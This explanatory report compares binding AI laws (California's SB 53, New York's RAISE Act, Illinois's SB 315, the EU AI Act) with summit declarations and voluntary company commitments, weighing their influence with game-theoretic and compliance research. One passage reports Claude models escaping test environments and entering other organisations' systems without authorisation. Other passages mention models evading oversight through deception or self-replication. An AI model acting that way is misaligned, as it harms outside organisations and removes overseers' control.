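# National AI regulation and international summit declarations: which has more influence on AI developers

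## What are AI summit declarations and AI laws, and what counts as influence?

An AI summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments sign at an international meeting about artificial intelligence. An AI law is a rule that a legislature or regulator can enforce in its own territory. Since 2023, governments have used both to try to make the companies that build the most capable AI systems more careful. They have also collected company commitments, which are public promises that a developer can break without legal penalty.

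Ministers can agree a declaration during a two-day meeting, while a statute has to pass a legislature and often doesn't apply until months or years later. Regulators can fine a company for breaking a statute but not for ignoring a declaration. Judging which has more influence on developers still requires evidence, because a company may keep a promise when its reputation depends on it, and legislators may only write existing industry practice into law.

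### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The declaration focuses on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The signatories warned that deliberate misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

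Only one paragraph deals with what developers should do. In it, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. The governments used no stronger verb than "encourage" towards companies, and they set no deadline and no standard for an adequate plan. They themselves took on building a shared scientific picture of the risks and writing risk-based policies at home, which they accepted would differ from country to country.

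South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced more texts than the first summit but drew slightly fewer signatories. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, although the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) notes that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person.

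The ministers' statement is the most technically specific document that governments signed at any of the four summits. The ministers named two capabilities that could create severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals of the whole process, which the Bletchley signatories had done only in passing.

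Companies made the more concrete promises in Seoul. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, explaining how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds.

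The strength of that last promise depends heavily on the thresholds, which the companies set themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may also revise their approach as long as they publish their reasons. The Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the original sixteen signatories, although the Chinese government did not sign in Seoul. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

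France held the third summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also lists UN bodies, charities and one AI company, Hugging Face. The statement's priorities were now access for poorer countries, openness and ethics, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them. The statement does not include the threshold proposals that ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped for.

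The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Neither government gave a detailed explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said only that the country signs what is in its national interest, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In *Expert Comment*, three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the British refusal to alignment with Washington and an existing preference for lighter rules. They welcomed the statement's turn away from existential threats. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw the same change but criticised it, telling Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits.

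India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven pillars: shared AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under security and trust, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley, governments had at least encouraged companies to explain their plans. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) concluded that the week brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91.

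This time the United States and the United Kingdom signed, as did China and Russia. The day before the text came out, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI, Free Malaysia Today reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an industry critic, took the American signature as a sign of how little the text demanded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build binding law on top of them. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

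The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the requests to developers shrank almost to nothing. The weaker requests may have helped attract more governments, but France and India also wanted different summits from the one Britain had held, and invited more countries. Weaker requests also don't explain why the United States signed the demanding text at Bletchley and refused the mild one in Paris. A company can hardly comply with the Paris or New Delhi texts, or breach them, because they contain next to nothing for a company to do. If the summits influenced developers, they most likely did so through the Bletchley texts and, above all, the Seoul ones.

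### Binding or not, domestic or international

Comparing national law with international declarations conflates whether a text is legally binding with whether it is domestic or international. All four combinations exist.

| | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | SB 53 in California (in force since 1 January 2026); the EU AI Act (2024) | Council of Europe convention on AI (20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified; not in force) |
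| **Not binding** | White House commitments of July 2023 (seven companies) and September 2026 (six companies) | Seoul commitments of May 2024 (16 companies, later 20); the four summits' declarations |

SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU AI Act belongs in the domestic column even though it covers 27 countries, because EU and national authorities can enforce it within the Union's territory, which is what matters to a developer. Some instruments don't fit into one cell. For example, companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, but those that sign it use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act.

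The White House commitments are voluntary promises to a single government. The Biden administration obtained the first set in 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). President Trump obtained the second on 29 September 2026 from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, these six promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee this work. The accord adds no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding, a phrase CBS News used in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers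 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was staying with self-regulation.

If a company improves its safety work because of one of these domestic promises to the White House, then promises can work, but the summits did not cause the improvement. And if SB 53 turns out to have changed companies' behavior more than the Seoul commitments did, the reason could be the legal penalty, or it could be that California is closer to the companies based there and better able to monitor them. Evidence of how companies respond to a binding international rule would help separate these two explanations.

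The nearest thing to such a rule is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The first governments signed it on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* now lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, according to the entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Kris Yotam's wiki. The only ratification so far is the EU's, deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at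 least four more parties must ratify, at least three of them members.

Even in force, the convention would bind states, and it would affect developers only through the measures each state took at home. According to the declarations in the Dutch database, the EU will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Norway will extend the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and Ukraine will take other measures of its own choosing. So the convention may never provide a clean test of binding international law, because its effect on companies will always be mixed with that of domestic law.

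### Influence and compliance

In the rest of this report, influence means the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without the law or declaration. Compliance means doing what a text asks, whether or not the text is the reason. We can judge compliance by comparing a developer's actions with the text's standard, because both can be observed. Judging influence requires comparing those actions with what the developer would have done without the text, which nobody can observe.

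A company can keep a commitment that didn't influence it, or break one that did. Suppose a company already plans to publish a safety framework in January 2025 when it signs the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and it publishes on schedule. It has complied fully, but the commitments had no influence on its decision to publish. Suppose a second company has no such plans, signs under pressure, and publishes a thin framework three months after the deadline. It has broken its commitment, but without that commitment it would not have published a framework at all. Counting kept and broken commitments would wrongly suggest that the first company was influenced more than the second.

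Influence also depends on which of three outcomes is being measured, each harder to verify than the last: a company publishes a document, a company changes a practice, or a risk falls. Publication is easy to check. Verifying a change in practice requires knowing what happens inside the company, such as whether staff ran the tests in the framework before a launch and whether a bad result delayed it. A fall in risk matters most and is the hardest to observe. Severe accidents are so rare that a few years without one are little evidence of lower risk, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a safeguard holds up when experts attack it.

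Much of what companies promised in Seoul concerns what they write or disclose, which is the lowest level of influence. Five of the eight numbered commitments begin this way. Two begin with a promise to set something out, and the other three with promises to articulate, provide transparency and explain. These five also contain some promises about conduct, including the promise not to deploy, but a company could meet much of what they require by publishing a well-drafted document.

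At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a report by Politico that by late April 2024, almost six months later, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The agreement influenced what developers promised as soon as it was announced, but if Politico was right, it had changed what at most one of the four did by that spring.

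### Four obstacles to attribution

Companies tend to sign commitments to do what they already do. Besides the new frameworks, the Seoul signatories affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what their models can and cannot do. If a practice is current, some of the signatories had it before they signed. Companies are also more likely to sign if signing is easy for them, so comparing signatories with other companies will overstate the influence of a voluntary text. Better evidence would be a company adopting a practice after signing that it lacked before, ideally one that it had resisted.

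Analysts often make the opposite error with laws and underestimate their influence, because companies act before a law applies. The AI Act dates from 13 June 2024, and its duties take effect in stages after that. Companies will start preparing early, so an analyst who compares their conduct just before and just after a deadline may find no change and conclude that the law did nothing. Summits have the same problem on a smaller scale. The British government told UK Parliament that it had used the run-up to Bletchley to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies. Any company that responded by publishing did so before any government signed the declaration. Analysts can measure from when companies first expected the text, but a longer period also includes more of the other things that might have changed companies' behaviour.

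The same event may also cause both a text and the change in company behaviour that follows it. Before the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The accord then included a promise that models would not hack into systems in unintended ways. If these companies now build tighter test environments, they would have had good reason to do so after the incidents even without the accord. Keeping the accord's promise of an independent board committee would be stronger evidence of its influence, since a flaw in a test environment does not by itself lead a company to reorganise its board.

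Finally, several texts overlap in time, and sometimes in wording. The Seoul commitments built on promises at Bletchley, the 2023 White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *AI Seoul Summit*. All seven companies that made the White House promises in 2023 signed again in Seoul. The pledge to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights appears in both the Seoul text and PYMNTS's account of the White House pledges, *White House*. If one of the seven improved the security of its weights in the summer of 2024, it was keeping both promises, and we can't tell from its conduct how much each contributed. It helps to look at something that only one text contains, such as Seoul's deadline for a published framework, or at companies that signed only one of them, such as Naver of South Korea and Zhipu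 of China, which signed in Seoul but had made no promise to the White House in 2023.

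## How can a promise without legal force change what a developer does?

A promise without legal penalties can still influence a developer by changing what it expects its rivals to do, or by making it lose support among the public, its staff or its investors if it behaves badly. Whether these pressures are enough depends largely on how much the developer stands to gain by breaking its word.

### Two developers deciding whether to test

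Suppose two developers are each about to release a new model. Each can test it fully for dangerous capabilities, which takes time and money, or skip the tests. Neither learns the other's choice until after making its own. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer overall, counting sales, reputation and the risk of an accident.

| What the developers do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 for skipping |
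|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One skips, the other tests | 3 for skipping, 0 for testing | 4 for skipping, 0 for testing | 2 for skipping, 0 for testing |
| Both skip | 2 each | 1 each | −1 each |

Game theorists named the stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In the version with two AI developers, each does best by copying its rival. If the rival tests, testing gives 4 and skipping gives 3. If the rival skips, testing gives 0 and skipping gives 2. This could describe an industry in which an accident at one company would make customers lose trust in all of them. Both developers do best when both test, so each would skip testing only if it doubted that the other would test.

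If a developer puts the chance that its rival will test at p, then testing is worth 4p on average and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so testing is better when p is above two-thirds. A promise that raises each developer's confidence that the other will test from 50% to 80% therefore changes what both of them do, even without a penalty. Once both expect testing, neither gains by breaking the promise.

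But the promise has to be credible, and words alone may not be enough. A developer that secretly plans to skip testing still prefers a rival that tests, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest developer, so its rival has reason to doubt the promise. An honest developer can make its promise more believable by spending money that would be wasted if it skipped testing, for example by booking outside testers well before the launch.

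In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival skips. This could describe a race in which the first company to launch takes most of the market. Both developers prefer testing together to skipping together, and may sincerely promise to test. But the promise fails because each still gains 1 by breaking it, even if it believes its rival will test.

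Now suppose a regulator catches every developer that skips testing and imposes a penalty of 2. A developer that skips then gets 2 if its rival tests and −1 if its rival skips, while a developer that tests still gets 3 and 0. Testing is the better choice in both cases, so neither developer has to trust the other. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect. If the regulator catches only some offenders, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of getting caught is above 50%, assuming the developer cares about its average result. The next section covers whether the penalties in actual statutes are large and likely enough.

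Losing staff, customers or investment can deter a developer from breaking a promise just as a regulator's fine would, if the loss is worth more than 1. Rivals can also punish each other if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose two developers both test until one skips, and then both skip for ever. Breaking the promise gains a developer 1 now but loses it 2 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the developer values the next round at less than a third of the present one. The threat works only if developers can find out whether their rivals tested. Carrying it out also means that more tests are skipped, which is bad for everyone else.

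### What each mechanism needs

A shared text works mainly by changing what developers expect of one another. A developer that would otherwise have to guess what its rivals regard as adequate testing knows at least what they have promised. This helps only if the most important rivals sign and the wording is precise enough for them to agree on what would count as a breach. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found it unclear what steps many of the commitments companies made in 2023 required. They recommended that each future commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

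A deadline makes delay a breach of the promise, whereas a company with no deadline can always say it is still working on it. The Seoul commitments made safety frameworks due by the next summit, so anyone could check on the day whether companies had delivered them. This kind of deadline works only if outsiders can recognise what is due and someone checks for it, and a following summit gives governments and journalists an occasion to do so. The 2023 White House commitments had no monitoring arrangement, and Wang and colleagues suggested that companies could report, six months after signing, what they had done about each promise. The drawback of a deadline is that companies focus on whatever is due, which may be only a document.

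Public comparison depends above all on information about performance. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) notes that a lack of such information is often a major barrier to cooperation between states, and the same problem arises with companies. To compare the 16 companies that had made the White House promises by July 2024, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched company documents for evidence on each. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

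These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security, which may explain part of the 17% average for protecting model weights. A developer can therefore start to climb the ranking by publishing more, without changing its practices. The ranking also measures compliance rather than influence. Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and wanted companies to report whether their commitments had changed what they did.

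A bad ranking hurts a company only if people it depends on act on it. Staff are the best informed, because they know whether the tests took place. They can put pressure on their employer if they are hard to replace and free to speak, but many also hold shares and gain from a fast launch. Investors will act if they think a broken promise will lose them money, for example through a lawsuit or a cancelled contract. Otherwise they may prefer a developer that skips the tests. Customers need a reason to care and another supplier of similar quality. A bank that answers to a regulator for the software it buys has more reason to ask about testing than someone using a free chatbot. It is hard to say how often these conditions hold for AI developers, so this is the most speculative of the four mechanisms.

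Critics doubt that promises without legal force change much. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, argues that without binding enforcement, companies can choose which guidelines to follow. This is an opinion she doesn't test, but it is what we would expect from the prisoner's dilemma. Companies would keep a promise if doing so hurt them less than the bad publicity from breaking it, and neglect the rest.

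### Why states choose texts that don't bind

Governments often leave penalties out of their agreements, which seems odd if penalties make promises more reliable. Guzman, writing about how states design these agreements, calls the practice puzzling. International law offers few ways to enforce a promise, yet states often choose soft law or omit monitoring and dispute settlement, which makes their promises even less credible.

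According to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991), governments choose informal agreements to avoid a formal and visible national pledge, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, and be able to change or renounce the terms later. A treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the country's reputation on it. Governments use informal agreements for major matters too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

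Lipson's other reasons fit the AI summits better than low visibility does, because governments announce their summit declarations to the world's press. Governments can finish a declaration at the summit, while the Council of Europe's convention on AI is still waiting for ratifications. Flexibility mattered too, since the United States could change its position from one summit to the next without withdrawing from anything. Lipson's account is plausible but not established. Twenty years later, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of it.

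*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as law that is legally binding, is precise, and gives a third party the power to interpret or apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. The Seoul commitments aren't binding and have no outside judge, but they set a precise deadline for frameworks. The New Delhi declaration is weak in all three respects. Governments that can't agree on a binding text could therefore still strengthen a voluntary one with clearer wording or an independent assessor.

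Abbott and Snidal also argue that soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps parties with different interests compromise and deal with uncertainty. In Seoul, ministers had yet to work out the risk thresholds, so a binding rule would have had to set them by guesswork or leave them vague. But Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft instruments often work against each other, which bears on the later question of whether declarations delay legislation.

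These are reasons for governments to sign, but they don't show whether developers will act. Some are even reasons to doubt that developers will, because when a text is easy to revise or renounce, signatories can also disregard it with little consequence.

### What high compliance does and doesn't prove

International relations scholars have had a similar argument about why states keep treaties. Treaties are legally binding, but many have no effective penalty for breaking them.

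Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They think that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that neither their assumption nor its rival, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, can be proved. But they give reasons for preferring theirs. Governments have limited time for analysis, so they follow an existing rule unless something has clearly changed. Officials work by standing procedures, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to do a lot of persuading. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes come to see those interests differently during the negotiations.

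When states fail to meet their commitments, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is usually unclear rules, a lack of capacity to carry them out, or social or economic changes that governments can't control, rather than deliberate cheating. As remedies, they favour better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

Much of this could apply to companies. A large developer has its own bureaucracy, and once a dangerous-capability test is on the launch checklist, a manager who wants to skip it has to argue for an exception. The explanation also fits some of the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave. The wording was vague, and several companies had promised to protect model weights even though they largely don't develop models.

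Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't considered that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

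Downs and colleagues therefore focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is close to influence, which concerns what the parties did rather than what the text requires. A treaty with no depth has no influence, even if every state complies with it.

Downs and colleagues then use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to model two states that would each gain by cheating on a tariff agreement. Both start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts them by 5% will hold if each state answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because they increase the temptation to cheat more than they increase the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the values chosen for the model, including an interest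 rate of 5%.

They cite arms control treaties that mostly let both sides continue with weapons programmes they had already planned, and others that governments knowingly broke. They concede that a few deep agreements have had no enforcement provisions, that any estimate of what states would otherwise have done is crude, and that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer among regulatory problems than game theorists suppose. The dispute is therefore partly about which game states are playing. Clear rules and good information may be enough in a stag hunt, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but in a prisoner's dilemma the parties also need a penalty.

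AI developers may be in both situations at once, depending on the promise. Publishing a safety framework costs a large company little, and rivals that don't publish one gain little advantage. Holding back a finished model because its risks are too high could cost a great deal, and rivals would pick up the customers. If Downs and colleagues are right, we should expect most signatories to publish. But when keeping a promise means giving up a valuable launch, we should expect developers to break it openly or set risk thresholds so high that no model reaches them. A compliance rate that counts both promises equally would hide this difference.

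### How the public judges a broken pledge

Public disapproval is one of the few penalties available when a text has no legal force. The political scientists Tingley and Tomz measured it for the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. As with the Seoul commitments, each participant in the agreement sets its own target and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it.

Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults. About half, chosen at random, were asked to imagine a future in which the United States had joined an international climate agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years. The others were asked to imagine that it had refused to join. When the choice was between doing nothing and a 25% cut costing each household $32 a month, the pledge raised support for the cut from 64% to 78%. When the alternative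 was a 10% cut costing $10 a month, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36% to 65%. Telling people that the agreement had no penalties did not change their answers.

Promising too little did harm in a follow-up experiment. A pledge to cut emissions by only 10% reduced support for the 25% option over the 10% one from 36% to 28%. People seem to have used the pledge as a benchmark and decided that the smaller effort was enough. This is worrying for the Seoul commitments, which let companies set their own thresholds.

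In 2022, Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied what happens after a government breaks its pledge. All 2,884 participants in the main experiment read that the United States had promised to cut emissions by 25%, and had then passed laws to cut them by 25%, by only 5%, or not at all. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

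| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Hardly anyone approved of doing nothing, with or without foreign criticism. The pledge can't fully explain this, since most people in the earlier study wanted action even without one. The middle row is more useful. Without foreign criticism, a government that did a fifth of what it had promised stood to gain only 9 points of approval by doing the rest. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, it stood to gain about 30.

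Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 22 points, but by only 8 when the government admitted that its critics were right and promised to do better. Telling other countries not to meddle helped far less. In a further experiment, it made no clear difference whether the critics were American allies.

Something similar probably happens with companies. Tingley and Tomz cite experiments in which companies won goodwill by taking partial steps on environmental problems, and research showing that campaign groups can deny them some of that goodwill. AI developers have often taken partial steps too, and criticism had the most effect in such cases in the climate experiment.

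The percentages are harder to apply to developers. An unpopular government can lose an election, but people who disapprove of a developer may keep using its products. Most Americans in these studies already wanted costly action on climate change, while probably far fewer people have a settled view on how a company should test a model for biological risks. Participants also knew the size of the shortfall, a 5% cut instead of the promised 25%, but nobody can put such a figure on how thoroughly a developer tested its model. Tingley and Tomz measured approval in imagined situations, so their results don't show whether disapproval of this size would change even a government's policy. A developer that misses a deadline, apologises and promises to do better might lose very little the first time, but Tingley and Tomz didn't test how often the public would accept the same apology.

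## How does a law change what a developer does?

A law can change a developer's behaviour even if no regulator fines anyone. It can force a company to reveal information, protect employees who report problems, and turn the company's own promises into legal duties. For the largest developers, these effects probably matter more than fines under the American state laws, because those fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The EU's fines are large enough to matter by themselves.

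### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

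The EU AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
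| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
| **Must publish** | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus the results of a yearly audit | Summary of training data |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
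| **Who may inspect** | Nobody under the act itself | Nobody under the act itself | Independent auditor | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they set risk thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about each model and report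 incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. An incident that has harmed no one is reportable only if a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California will therefore receive few reports of near misses. All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

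The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail" and lets a new state office add reporting requirements. Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers to make the auditors' pay depend on the result.

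### How a voluntary code relates to binding duties

The AI Act sets out safety duties only in general terms. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and governments. For example, signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market. They also promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have longer to report some other kinds of harm.

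Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which the European Commission describes as guidance that "does not impose obligations". The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory but not Meta, though both have the same legal duties. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must do this for transparency and copyright.

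Signing the Code mainly makes it easier to deal with the regulator. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that for companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus on checking that they do so. The Commission must also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. It promised that, until August 2026, it would not accuse signatories of violating the Act if they had not yet carried out everything in the Code.

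According to the Commission, following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Breaking it is not automatically an infringement, although the company would then have to show how else it had met its legal duty. Some commentators give the Code more legal force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, calls the Code's rules on incidents binding.

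If companies follow the Code, that is weak evidence that voluntary promises work, because the Code has a binding law behind it and the Seoul commitments did not.

### How much a fine is worth

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion is thinking about breaking a rule. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, and $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. If the developer sees a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine in each place, the expected fine is $150 million in the EU and $100,000, or about one minute of the company's revenue, in California.

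Suppose skipping some safety tests would bring a launch forward by two weeks and earn an extra $20 million. The expected European fine would outweigh this gain, but the Californian fine would not, even if the developer were certain to pay it. California would have to prove 1,500 violations for its fines to match the European maximum.

New York's original penalties would have made little difference. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators cut both maximums by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Even $30 million is 0.06% of this developer's turnover.

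Since fines can hardly deter a company of this size, SB 53 has to work through the company's fear of exposure, or through managers and lawyers who obey the law without weighing the fine against the profit. Fear of exposure is also supposed to make companies keep voluntary promises, but a company that lies about its safety practices under SB 53 risks a lawsuit from the state as well as bad publicity.

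The calculation leaves out a lot, including the true chance of a fine. The 10% is invented, and the real chance may differ between the two places. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies when assessing compliance, so it may rarely fine anyone. It must also show that an infringement was intentional or negligent, and keep the fine proportionate. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and may never hear about the violation.

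It also assumes a single violation. A developer that ignored its framework when releasing five models might have committed five violations or many more, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. In both places, legal fees, managers' time, lost customers and any action regulators took besides imposing fines would add to the cost.

### What laws can do besides fining

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. A company that promised in Seoul not to deploy a model above a certain risk threshold could break that promise without legal penalty, but if it puts the same promise in its SB 53 framework, the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

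California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law did not cause those frameworks to be published. It could influence these companies only by making them follow their frameworks more closely, keep publishing when they would rather stop, or disclose more than before.

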